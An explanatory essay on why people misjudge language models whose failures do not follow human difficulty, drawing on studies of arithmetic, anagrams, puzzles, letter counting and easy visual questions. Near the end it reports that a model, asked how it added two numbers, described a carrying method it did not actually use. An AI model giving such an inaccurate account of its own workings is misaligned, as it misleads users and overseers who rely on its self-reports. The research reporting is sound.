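# Why people overestimate or underestimate AI systems on tasks whose difficulty does not match human intuitions

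## What uneven ability is and how it misleads people

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve some problems that defeat most people and fail others that almost anyone could do with a pencil. In *ChatGPT-4 with Code Interpreter can be used to solve introductory college-level vector calculus*, Kumar and Kats (2023) gave ChatGPT thirteen problems of the kind that second-year engineering students meet, starting a new chat for every attempt. ChatGPT-4 correctly calculated the total charge in a cube whose charge density varies from point to point, which takes a triple integral, in all ten attempts. But it got the determinant of a matrix with only zeros below its diagonal right in just nine of fifteen attempts, although this only requires multiplying the numbers on the diagonal, in this case 6.5 × 6 × 3.3 × 3. It also made a mistake in one of ten attempts to subtract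 one small table of whole numbers from another.

Hardly any engineering student can set up and evaluate a triple integral but not multiply four short decimals. An instructor who had watched ChatGPT-4 do the integral would therefore have trusted it with the multiplication, and one who had seen only the botched multiplication would have assumed it couldn't do calculus. The first would have overestimated the model and the second would have underestimated it, because both assumed that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for the model as for students.

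Most of the famous examples come from models of 2022 to 2024, and specific mistakes soon become outdated. Kumar and Kats had already found that ChatGPT-4 got the integral, the determinant and the subtraction right every time when it used Code Interpreter, a feature that lets the model write and run short Python programs. But newer models are still uneven. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers and write only the answer, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on them, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. A more everyday example spread online in February 2026: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? You should drive, because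 the car has to be there, but 42 of the 53 models in a test described in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* recommended walking.

### The terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a chunk of text, often several letters or digits, that the model reads and writes as one unit. GPT-5, for example, reads a long number three digits at a time. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One popular benchmark consists of about eight thousand elementary-school word problems.

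Human difficulty is how likely people are to fail a task. It can be a measured failure rate or the rate people expect, and the two may differ. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used expected rates. It surveyed people, mostly non-experts, and used their answers to score each task from 0 to 100, the percentage of the time they would expect an average person to fail. Unscrambling the letters "efe" scored about 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 about 35, and one sum of two numbers with twenty or more digits nearly 99.

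Model difficulty is how likely a given AI model is to fail the same task. Estimating it takes repeated attempts, because a model can answer the same question differently from one chat to the next. For ChatGPT-4 in 2023, the estimate is 40% on the determinant and 0% on the integral. These figures are rough, since ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about a quarter. By these estimates, the determinant is harder for the model than the integral, which is the reverse of what one would expect among students.

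Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities compared with the pattern of abilities found in people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". They point out that people are jagged too, since nobody is equally good at everything, so they use a whole population as the baseline, either adults in general or experts in the task. A population also has strong and weak subjects, and a model that shared them would count as smooth, however much better or worse it was overall. Morris and colleagues propose an index of how far a model departs from the population's pattern.

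OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how the abilities of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT-4, depart from the human pattern. The model placed in the top 1% on the semifinal of a national biology olympiad and in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for students up to the end of high school, but only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, the version for younger students. A gap between biology and programming is common in people, but doing better on the older students' test than on the younger students' test is stranger. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023) reports a similar reversal, although its problem sets were small and haphazard by the testers' own account. GPT-4 solved a linear algebra problem that would challenge strong students but failed questions about eclipses that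 average high school students should find easy.

Such reversals mislead people because related human abilities tend to occur together. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, and The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts this with AI, where skill at one problem is a poor guide to skill at a similar one. People also learn to add long before they learn to integrate, and the later skill depends on the earlier one, so Bie and colleagues call arithmetic and advanced mathematics "strongly ordered" in humans. Some evidence suggests that people's test scores also vary less than models' scores. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a battery of tests of cognitive functions, scores ranged over 9.44 points on average for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. That probably overstates the contrast, because averaging over a group hides individual weaknesses, and the spread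 among models seems to include differences between strong and weak models.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

This observation predates language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for so long that people do both superbly without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is more recent, and he thought it seems hard because people are still bad at it.

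Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims that difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI. People often repeat the paradox in a stronger form, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI and vice versa. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at picking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Yet ChatGPT-4 got multiplication wrong in 2023, even though it is the textbook example of a task that is easy for machines. "AI" does not have one lasting profile of strengths, and a list based on calculators or chess programs is a poor guide to language models.

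A more basic problem with the stronger form is that it depends on which tasks one picks. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would involve sampling tasks, establishing how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the two against each other. AI researchers have in effect plotted only the tasks that interest them. They ignore the endless number of tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and pay little attention to those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain are bound to show a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues similarly that people remember the cases that surprised them, and that nobody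 is surprised that both children and computers can add single digits.

Narayanan also doubts that the paradox can predict anything. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a task that would stay hard for machines, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013.

The criticism is right that human difficulty and model difficulty are not opposites, but it gives no reason to think they are the same. A model that fails mostly where people expect can still mislead them badly if enough of its failures are unexpected. How many are unexpected has to be measured, and the answer depends on the tasks people actually bring to the model.

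The term "jagged" comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute wrote in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) that the danger for professionals is having no obvious signal of which side of the frontier a task is on.

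The term "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it in a social media post for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet stumble over very simple ones. His example was a model that had just wrongly answered which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) reports that Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and that Karpathy conceded twenty minutes later that he might have come across it. News reports still tend to credit Karpathy with the term. In the same post, quoted in The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy used people as the yardstick, saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards".

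### Where people expect too much and where too little

Narayanan's point about the forgotten tasks suggests a table with all four combinations. The expectations in the table are those of someone who relies on human projection, the assumption that what makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for AI.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Adding single digits. People expect success and get it. | Multiplying four short decimals (ChatGPT-4, 2023); counting tangled loops in a picture (models of mid-2026). People expect success and get failure: **overestimation**. |
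| **Hard for people** | Evaluating a triple integral (ChatGPT-4, 2023). People expect failure and get success: **underestimation**. | Predicting stock prices. People expect failure and get it. |

A task's place in this table can change with the tools the AI has and the person it is compared with. In one study, calculating a determinant went from hard to easy for ChatGPT-4 when it could use Code Interpreter. A triple integral is hard for the average adult but routine for an engineer. The labels "easy" and "hard" also leave out differences in failure rates between tasks with the same label.

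The table describes someone who has not yet seen the model at work. Once people have seen it, each kind of surprise encourages the opposite error. Seeing the model evaluate the integral corrects an underestimate, but it also raises expectations for everything people find easier than integrals, including the multiplication that the model is apt to get wrong. Similarly, someone who sees the model get the multiplication wrong learns that it is unreliable at multiplication, but also wrongly infers that it can't do integrals.

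A better model can mislead people more than a worse one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Early language models failed so regularly at sums as simple as 20 + 183 that nobody used them for addition. Later models managed additions of fifty digits or more, so people could reasonably start to treat them as calculators. These people are let down when the model fails at "Add 3913 and 92". They may be even more baffled when it gets the answer right after they retype the question as "3913 + 92 =".

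A model's uneven ability can lead people to mistaken judgements through several steps. The model's profile is its chance of failure on each task that anyone might give it. People see only a sample of this profile, which depends on what they use the model for and what others choose to show them. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's contrast between two sides of current models. Someone who asks a chatbot casual questions may see it fail, while a programmer sees a model restructure an entire code base. People then infer from their sample how the model will do on tasks they have not tried. Human projection affects this step, because people assume that tasks harder for humans are also harder for the model. Then they act on the inference. The programmer may hand over a task without checking the result, and the casual user may do by hand what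 the model could have done, or forecast that AI will not affect skilled work for decades. A mistake can enter at any of these steps, so a fairer sample is of limited help to someone who still judges the model by what humans find difficult.

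## How far human difficulty predicts model failure

Human projection would do little harm if models failed mainly on the tasks that people find hard. In a large study published in *Nature* in September 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty predicted model failure well on average. But the models also failed on easy tasks, where users have little reason to look for mistakes. The models in that study are now old, and tests of newer ones have given mixed results.

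### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

Ten of the 32 models were GPT models from OpenAI, the latest being two versions of GPT-4. Ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The study calls some of the models "raw" because they had only the initial training on text, and the others "shaped-up" because they were also trained to follow instructions or to give answers that human raters preferred. It left out models that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so it has no results for today's reasoning models.

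Every model attempted five sets of tasks.

| Task set | What the model had to do | Items | What made an item harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | A less well-known starting city |
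| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference schedule | 730 | Longer texts and bigger changes |

The number of carries in an addition and the number of letters in an anagram can't be compared directly, so the researchers converted each measure to their survey's 0-to-100 scale of expected human failure. An anagram of seven letters scored about 50 and one of sixteen letters about 97. Scores in some sets were very high because the survey included few experts. In the geography set, a question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored about 92, so "easy" there may only mean less hard than the rest.

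The researchers put each item to each model in 15 phrasings taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the internet. They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words as far as the settings allowed, so that differences between answers would mostly reflect the phrasing. A program sorted the resulting answers, about 4.2 million in total, into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where "avoidant" covers both refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

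Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. Someone who knows nothing about a model can therefore roughly guess how likely it is to answer a question correctly from how hard the question looks.

Yet the models were far from perfect on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got even 60% of them right. The GPT models failed on easy anagrams, and both families failed on the easiest geography and transformation tasks. GPT-4 came closest to having a range of difficulty without errors, answering science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. On other tasks, it improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly on items of medium and high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones.

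The newer models also gave more wrong answers, because they almost stopped avoiding questions. Raw models often responded with text that was clearly not an answer, whereas GPT-4 nearly always gave a plausible one. The extra training seems to have caused much of this change. BLOOM and LLaMA include nine pairs of models with the same initial training, one raw and one shaped-up, and the shaped-up models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Size also contributed, since larger raw models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, as well as more right ones.

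Avoiding a question is most useful when the model is likely to get it wrong. But the models rarely avoided harder questions more often, and where they did, avoidance seldom rose faster than errors. They didn't reliably avoid questions at any level of difficulty.

Rephrasing the question didn't solve the problem either. The shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording than the raw ones, but some phrasings that did well on hard items did worse on easy ones. A user who chooses a wording because it worked on a hard problem could get more errors with it on easy ones.

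### How a model can follow human difficulty and still fail easy tasks

Suppose a model's accuracy falls evenly from 95% on the easiest tasks to 50% on the hardest. If we divide the tasks into 30 groups by difficulty and compare the groups' accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues did for each set of items, each group has a lower accuracy than the one before it. The rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy, which depends only on their order, is then −1, the strongest negative correlation possible.

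If a user gives the model 1,000 of the easiest tasks and 1,000 of the hardest, it makes 50 errors on the easy tasks and 500 on the hard ones. A user who checks only the hard tasks will miss all 50 errors on the easy ones, even if they catch the other 500. The missed errors may not matter in answers to a pub quiz, but they matter more in lists of a patient's prescribed drugs, which one of the study's transformation tasks asked for.

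Now suppose a new version of the model gets 80% of the hardest tasks right, but still 95% of the easiest. Total errors fall from 550 to 250, while the share on the easiest tasks rises from 9% to 20%. The new model is better, but human difficulty predicts its mistakes less well. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo roughly followed this pattern.

The rank correlation doesn't reflect such a change, since it is −1 for both versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the items that people find hard. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. If accuracy falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the measure equals the slope of the curve at its steepest point. The researchers convert this number, *x*, to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 ×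 *x*/(*x* + 1). In the example, the new version has the flatter curve and so the lower concordance.

The shaped-up models were more accurate than the raw ones, but their correct answers were less concordant with human difficulty. A model can have high concordance without being good, however. One that could only add single digits might have perfect concordance, and users would quickly learn what to use it for.

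### Whether people catch the errors

A model that errs on easy tasks can still be safe to use if people notice its errors. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues looked for safe operating regions, which are ranges of difficulty where the model almost never errs or people reliably catch its errors. Participants marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure; the dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct.

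This mistake was rare enough only on easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams. Both are unusually easy to check. Anyone can see whether a proposed word uses all sixteen letters of an anagram, even though few people could unscramble them. By contrast, checking an answer about which city near Toronto has the most people takes about as much work as finding the answer oneself.

People recognised which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. This makes the user in the example look optimistic. If people who check the hard tasks accept, say, a third of the wrong answers, about 170 errors get through on those tasks, more than three times as many as on the easy ones. In that case, people's inability to judge the hard tasks is a larger problem than their expecting too much of a model on the easy ones.

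Most of the participants were non-experts. A chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry, so the result applies best to people who ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well, which is a common use.

### Comparing people and newer models item by item

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared people and models on the same questions, often measuring people's success rather than their expectations. Human and model difficulty match most closely on sentences that are hard to understand. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 models on seven types of these sentences. Four were garden-path sentences, which the reader at first misinterprets. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question of whether the man hunted the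 deer. The expected answer is no, because the sentence only states that the deer ran.

People saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. They got 28.3% right on average, and 13.3% on the type with the deer. Guessing would give about 50%, so the sentences must have misled most people, although running out of time also counted as a mistake.

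The larger a model was, the more its ranking of the seven types tended to resemble the human one. The rank correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it compares only the order of seven averages and doesn't reflect large differences in the scores. When Amouyal and colleagues set GPT-5 to think as little as possible, it got 32% right on the type with the deer but 100% on sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", where people got 36.9%. A reader who had struggled with both types could guess which would be harder for GPT-5 but would badly underestimate its score on the second. With more thinking, GPT-5 improved by 29 to 55 percentage points on the four garden-path types and got 88.9% right overall.

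Dutch word puzzles show a similar pattern for a newer model. In the puzzles that van Noord and Voors (2026) built for *The Shared Word*, three clues lead to a single word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Each of the 200 test puzzles went to three native speakers, who solved 54% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them.

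| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is still more likely to fail on puzzles that people find hard. About half of its errors fall on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which make up about a fifth of the test. But it solved nearly three quarters of those 43. Some of them may not be very hard, since if 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three people in a row will still fail it about a third of the time. Van Noord and Voors looked through the 43 puzzles and found no single reason why the model did so well on them.

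The table also differs from the 2024 results in showing clear progress on the easy items, if progress is measured by the proportional fall in failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 4.7% of the easiest puzzles, compared with 21.1% for GPT-4.1, a fall of 78%. On the hardest puzzles the failure rate fell by 60%, although the gain in percentage points was larger. The 4.7% amounts to fewer than three puzzles, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

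In trivia, a question's topic can affect model accuracy more than its difficulty level. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a quiz site that labels each question as beginner, confirmed or expert. Average accuracy fell by 12 points across the three levels, from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert. Guessing would give 25%. Ministral-8B scored 27 points lower on music than on history.

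The same mismatch appears in individual questions. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant.

Mosolova and Seddah also had five French speakers answer questions on the six topics where the models did best and the six where they did worst. On the worst topics, which included French cheeses and the tennis player John McEnroe, the speakers' accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models' accuracy stayed close to chance at every level, and they did no better on beginner questions about cheese than on expert ones.

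This contrast is suggestive, but the way the topics were picked exaggerates it. If a model's average on a topic is close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, it can't score much higher at one level without scoring below 25% at another. Choosing the topics with the lowest model averages therefore almost guarantees a flat line for the models, and nobody chose the topics for being hard for people. All the models were also fairly small, with publicly available weights, and none could look anything up in the main test. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 47% to 79% when it could search the web.

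Human difficulty predicts model failure least well in word games that depend on spelling. In the New York Times' Spelling Bee, players form as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared the share of players who missed a word with how often models missed it. Across 58 puzzles, with results from 10,000 players for each, they found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.42. Some players may have used the game's hints.

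Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. The models were Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all small or mid-sized by 2025 standards. Long words were a far bigger obstacle for small models than for people. No model used a forbidden letter in its final list, so the models had trouble coming up with words, not following the rule. A missing word is also weaker evidence of inability than a wrong answer, because the models were told to list as many words as possible and were never asked about "data" in particular.

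Human difficulty can also be only weakly related to model failure on professional questions. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the European Union's AI Act, which an annotator had rated for difficulty. The correlation between difficulty and correctness was −0.16 under loose marking and −0.24 under strict marking, and only the second was statistically significant. On one set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's errors had no relation to human difficulty.

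### Easy questions in late 2026

The newest large test, *Humanity's First Exam*, consists entirely of questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google published it on 24 November. One of its 544 questions shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

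The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, giving a model credit for a family of four questions only if all 16 of its answers were correct, with four attempts at each question (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same five models averaged 85.8% by this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 was outside the top five at 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

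Part of this drop is arithmetic, because sixteen correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors fell at random, it would pass 61% of the families. The five models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. This helps users in one way, because a model that fails on the same few kinds of question is more predictable than one whose errors are random. But users still have to find out which kinds these are, and they can't do that by judging how hard the questions are for people.

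The exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because it was built from questions that models had failed. It includes an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in an otherwise so capable model. The failure rate on all the easy questions people ask could be much lower.

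Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over six months. The way questions were selected would probably produce some apparent improvement even if the models were no better, because a question could qualify through a single chance error in twenty answers, and models will answer most such questions correctly the next time.

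According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters got each original question right, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. If people's errors were random, someone with that accuracy would answer sixteen in a row correctly only about one time in five. The exam shows that the best models still make mistakes where users would expect none, and that a single correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, but it doesn't show that these models are less reliable than people at easy tasks.

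Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position, direction or path or miscounted objects. Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts images in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so the large number of visual questions only partly explains this. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

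### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the correlation. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the correlation is −1 across 30 groups of tasks. If we instead correlate difficulty with whether each individual answer is right, it is only about −0.29, because the result on a single task depends heavily on chance. The high correlations in the *Nature* study, which used groups, and the −0.24 for questions on the AI Act could therefore come from models whose accuracy follows human difficulty about equally closely. This doesn't fully explain the modest correlations in the Spelling Bee result, because Tuck and Verma averaged over many model configurations, which removes some of the chance.

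The correlation also depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues included one-digit and hundred-digit sums, and almost any solver will do better on the one-digit sums. If we keep only the easiest tenth of the tasks in the example, the correlation for individual answers shrinks from −0.29 to −0.05, although the model is the same. Human difficulty can therefore help a person choose between an easy task and a very hard one, but it is nearly useless for predicting which five of a hundred easy tasks will go wrong.

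The studies also measure difficulty differently. The *Nature* study used how hard people expect a task to be, which is what matters when someone decides whether to trust an answer. The studies of Dutch puzzles and the Spelling Bee used how well people did. People's failures can reflect limits that don't apply to the model, such as the five seconds they had to answer questions about garden-path sentences. The trivia levels are labels from a quiz site, and the ratings for the AI Act come from an annotator. A weak correlation between a rough label and model failure may mean that the label measures human difficulty poorly, not that the model differs from people.

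Human difficulty is also likely to predict model failure better within one kind of task, where harder items contain more of the same work, than across topics. A longer sum gives both a person and a model more chances to make a mistake, so both tend to fail more as the numbers grow. But a question about a cheese is easy for people who have eaten it, and a model can't draw on that experience.

GPT-4 and its contemporaries made frequent errors on short anagrams and simple edits, and the study that tested them found no sign that progress was removing such errors. Results on the Dutch puzzles suggest that progress is now removing them on at least some text tasks, and that reasoning before answering accounts for part of the gain. Of the puzzles that all three people got right, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.4% with reasoning off and 95.3% at the highest reasoning setting. The older pattern persists most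 clearly on tasks involving pictures. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 still failed most of the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which people found easy.

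## Why a model can fail a task that people find easy

People find it easy to count the letters in a word, multiply two numbers or count the loops in a picture. Language models fail at these tasks for different reasons, so a remedy for one failure may not help with another. Much of the detailed evidence comes from older or smaller models and may not fully apply to the best models of late 2026.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

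In the best-known failure, most models of 2024 answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the usual explanation that the model receives a number standing for a token rather than a row of ten letters, and the number contains no information about which letters are in the token. Developers accept this because, as *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) explains, a model needs fewer predictions to complete a text if frequent sequences of characters have their own tokens.

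As a result, models can do worse on tasks people find easy than on tasks people find hard. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested a range of models on simple questions about 500 random English words, such as how many characters a word has. The models did about as badly as they did on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, or worse.

But models can usually spell, so hidden letters can't be the whole explanation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. This ability also explains why GPT-4 correctly answers three when the user first asks it to list the letters of "strawberry" and then to count the r's in the list.

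Models have trouble counting letters when they must answer straight away. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of small models from three families to find where the error arises. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. A simple classifier trained on these numbers could identify the correct letter count in the early and middle layers, even for words that were not in its training set. Yet the models' own answers were little better than guesses among one, two and three. By swapping internal states between prompts, the researchers traced part of the problem to the last layers, which lowered the probability of the correct count in favour of a more common answer. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1".

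Tokens still affect how hard the counting is. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models with publicly available weights could count the characters in various strings. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% on English words that formed one token and 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, which probably explains some of the drop, so the comparison with random strings of the same lengths is better evidence. Random strings such as "xqfb" contain few common sequences, so they split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 in the English words. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, 25 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between English and random text, and in 23 of them the models did better on the random text, which people are unlikely to find easier.

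The strawberry question seems to be solved, at least in ChatGPT, whose official account announced the fix in April 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that when a journalist tried "cranberry" instead, GPT-5.5 counted two r's, one too few. The journalist suspected that only "strawberry" had been fixed. A month later, AI summaries in Google's search results counted one f in "Google" and two m's in "Gemini", according to Divya (2026), in *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*. These are single answers, possibly from settings that favour speed over written reasoning, so they show that the products people use still miscount letters, but not how often current models do.

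### Common tasks and likely answers

The "1" that small models give for almost any letter count is an example of a wider tendency. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues argued that predicting a language model's failures should start from what its developers trained it to do, mainly to predict the next word in internet text. If so, a model should do better when the task is common in such text, and when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text. Neither factor would affect a program that simply followed the rule for the task.

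The researchers tested the first prediction with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers. A shift of three is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one is the obvious textbook example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two, so someone who had seen GPT-4 decode those ciphers would reasonably have expected it to decode a shift of two.

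Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples are common online, while the second has no special use. Given 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 for the first formula, but for the second it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

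A sorting test makes it less likely that the rare tasks were harder in some way the researchers had overlooked. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% of the time in reverse alphabetical order, and alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in a large sample of web text. GPT-4 had no general problem with sorting backwards, since its accuracy on numbers was almost the same in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which are mentioned about equally often in the sample.

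The second prediction, about likely answers, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits a cipher, so the second factor should be irrelevant. But a model understands the cipher imperfectly. Suppose it estimates that the correct sentence fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common. The wrong sentence is then about eleven times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models literally do it.

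GPT-4 can fail a simple task when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. When it decoded messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it got 51% right if the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% if it was a jumble of unlikely words. In one odd but grammatical sentence, it changed the name "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "our Copyright Users" to "our Prophetic Users". When asked to count a row of 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

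A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 almost closed the gap between common and rare tasks. When the task was to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, instead of the first letters, GPT-4's accuracy was 3% and o1's was 99.9%. The gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all start with the letter i. o1 also still did clearly better when the correct answer was a likely one. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning before it reached an unlikely answer.

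The 2024 results are for a preview version of o1, and models have improved a great deal since. It is unclear how large these effects are in late 2026, and on tasks this simple they may be too small to notice. But developers still begin by training models to predict text, so the same bias could appear on harder tasks, where a model's predictions are less certain.

### How a network adds and why it struggles to multiply

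Most people add 36 and 59 by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku does it, and found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the sum as something near 92. The other uses only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

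When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning how to add. A user who asks a model to explain its arithmetic may therefore think it adds the way a person does.

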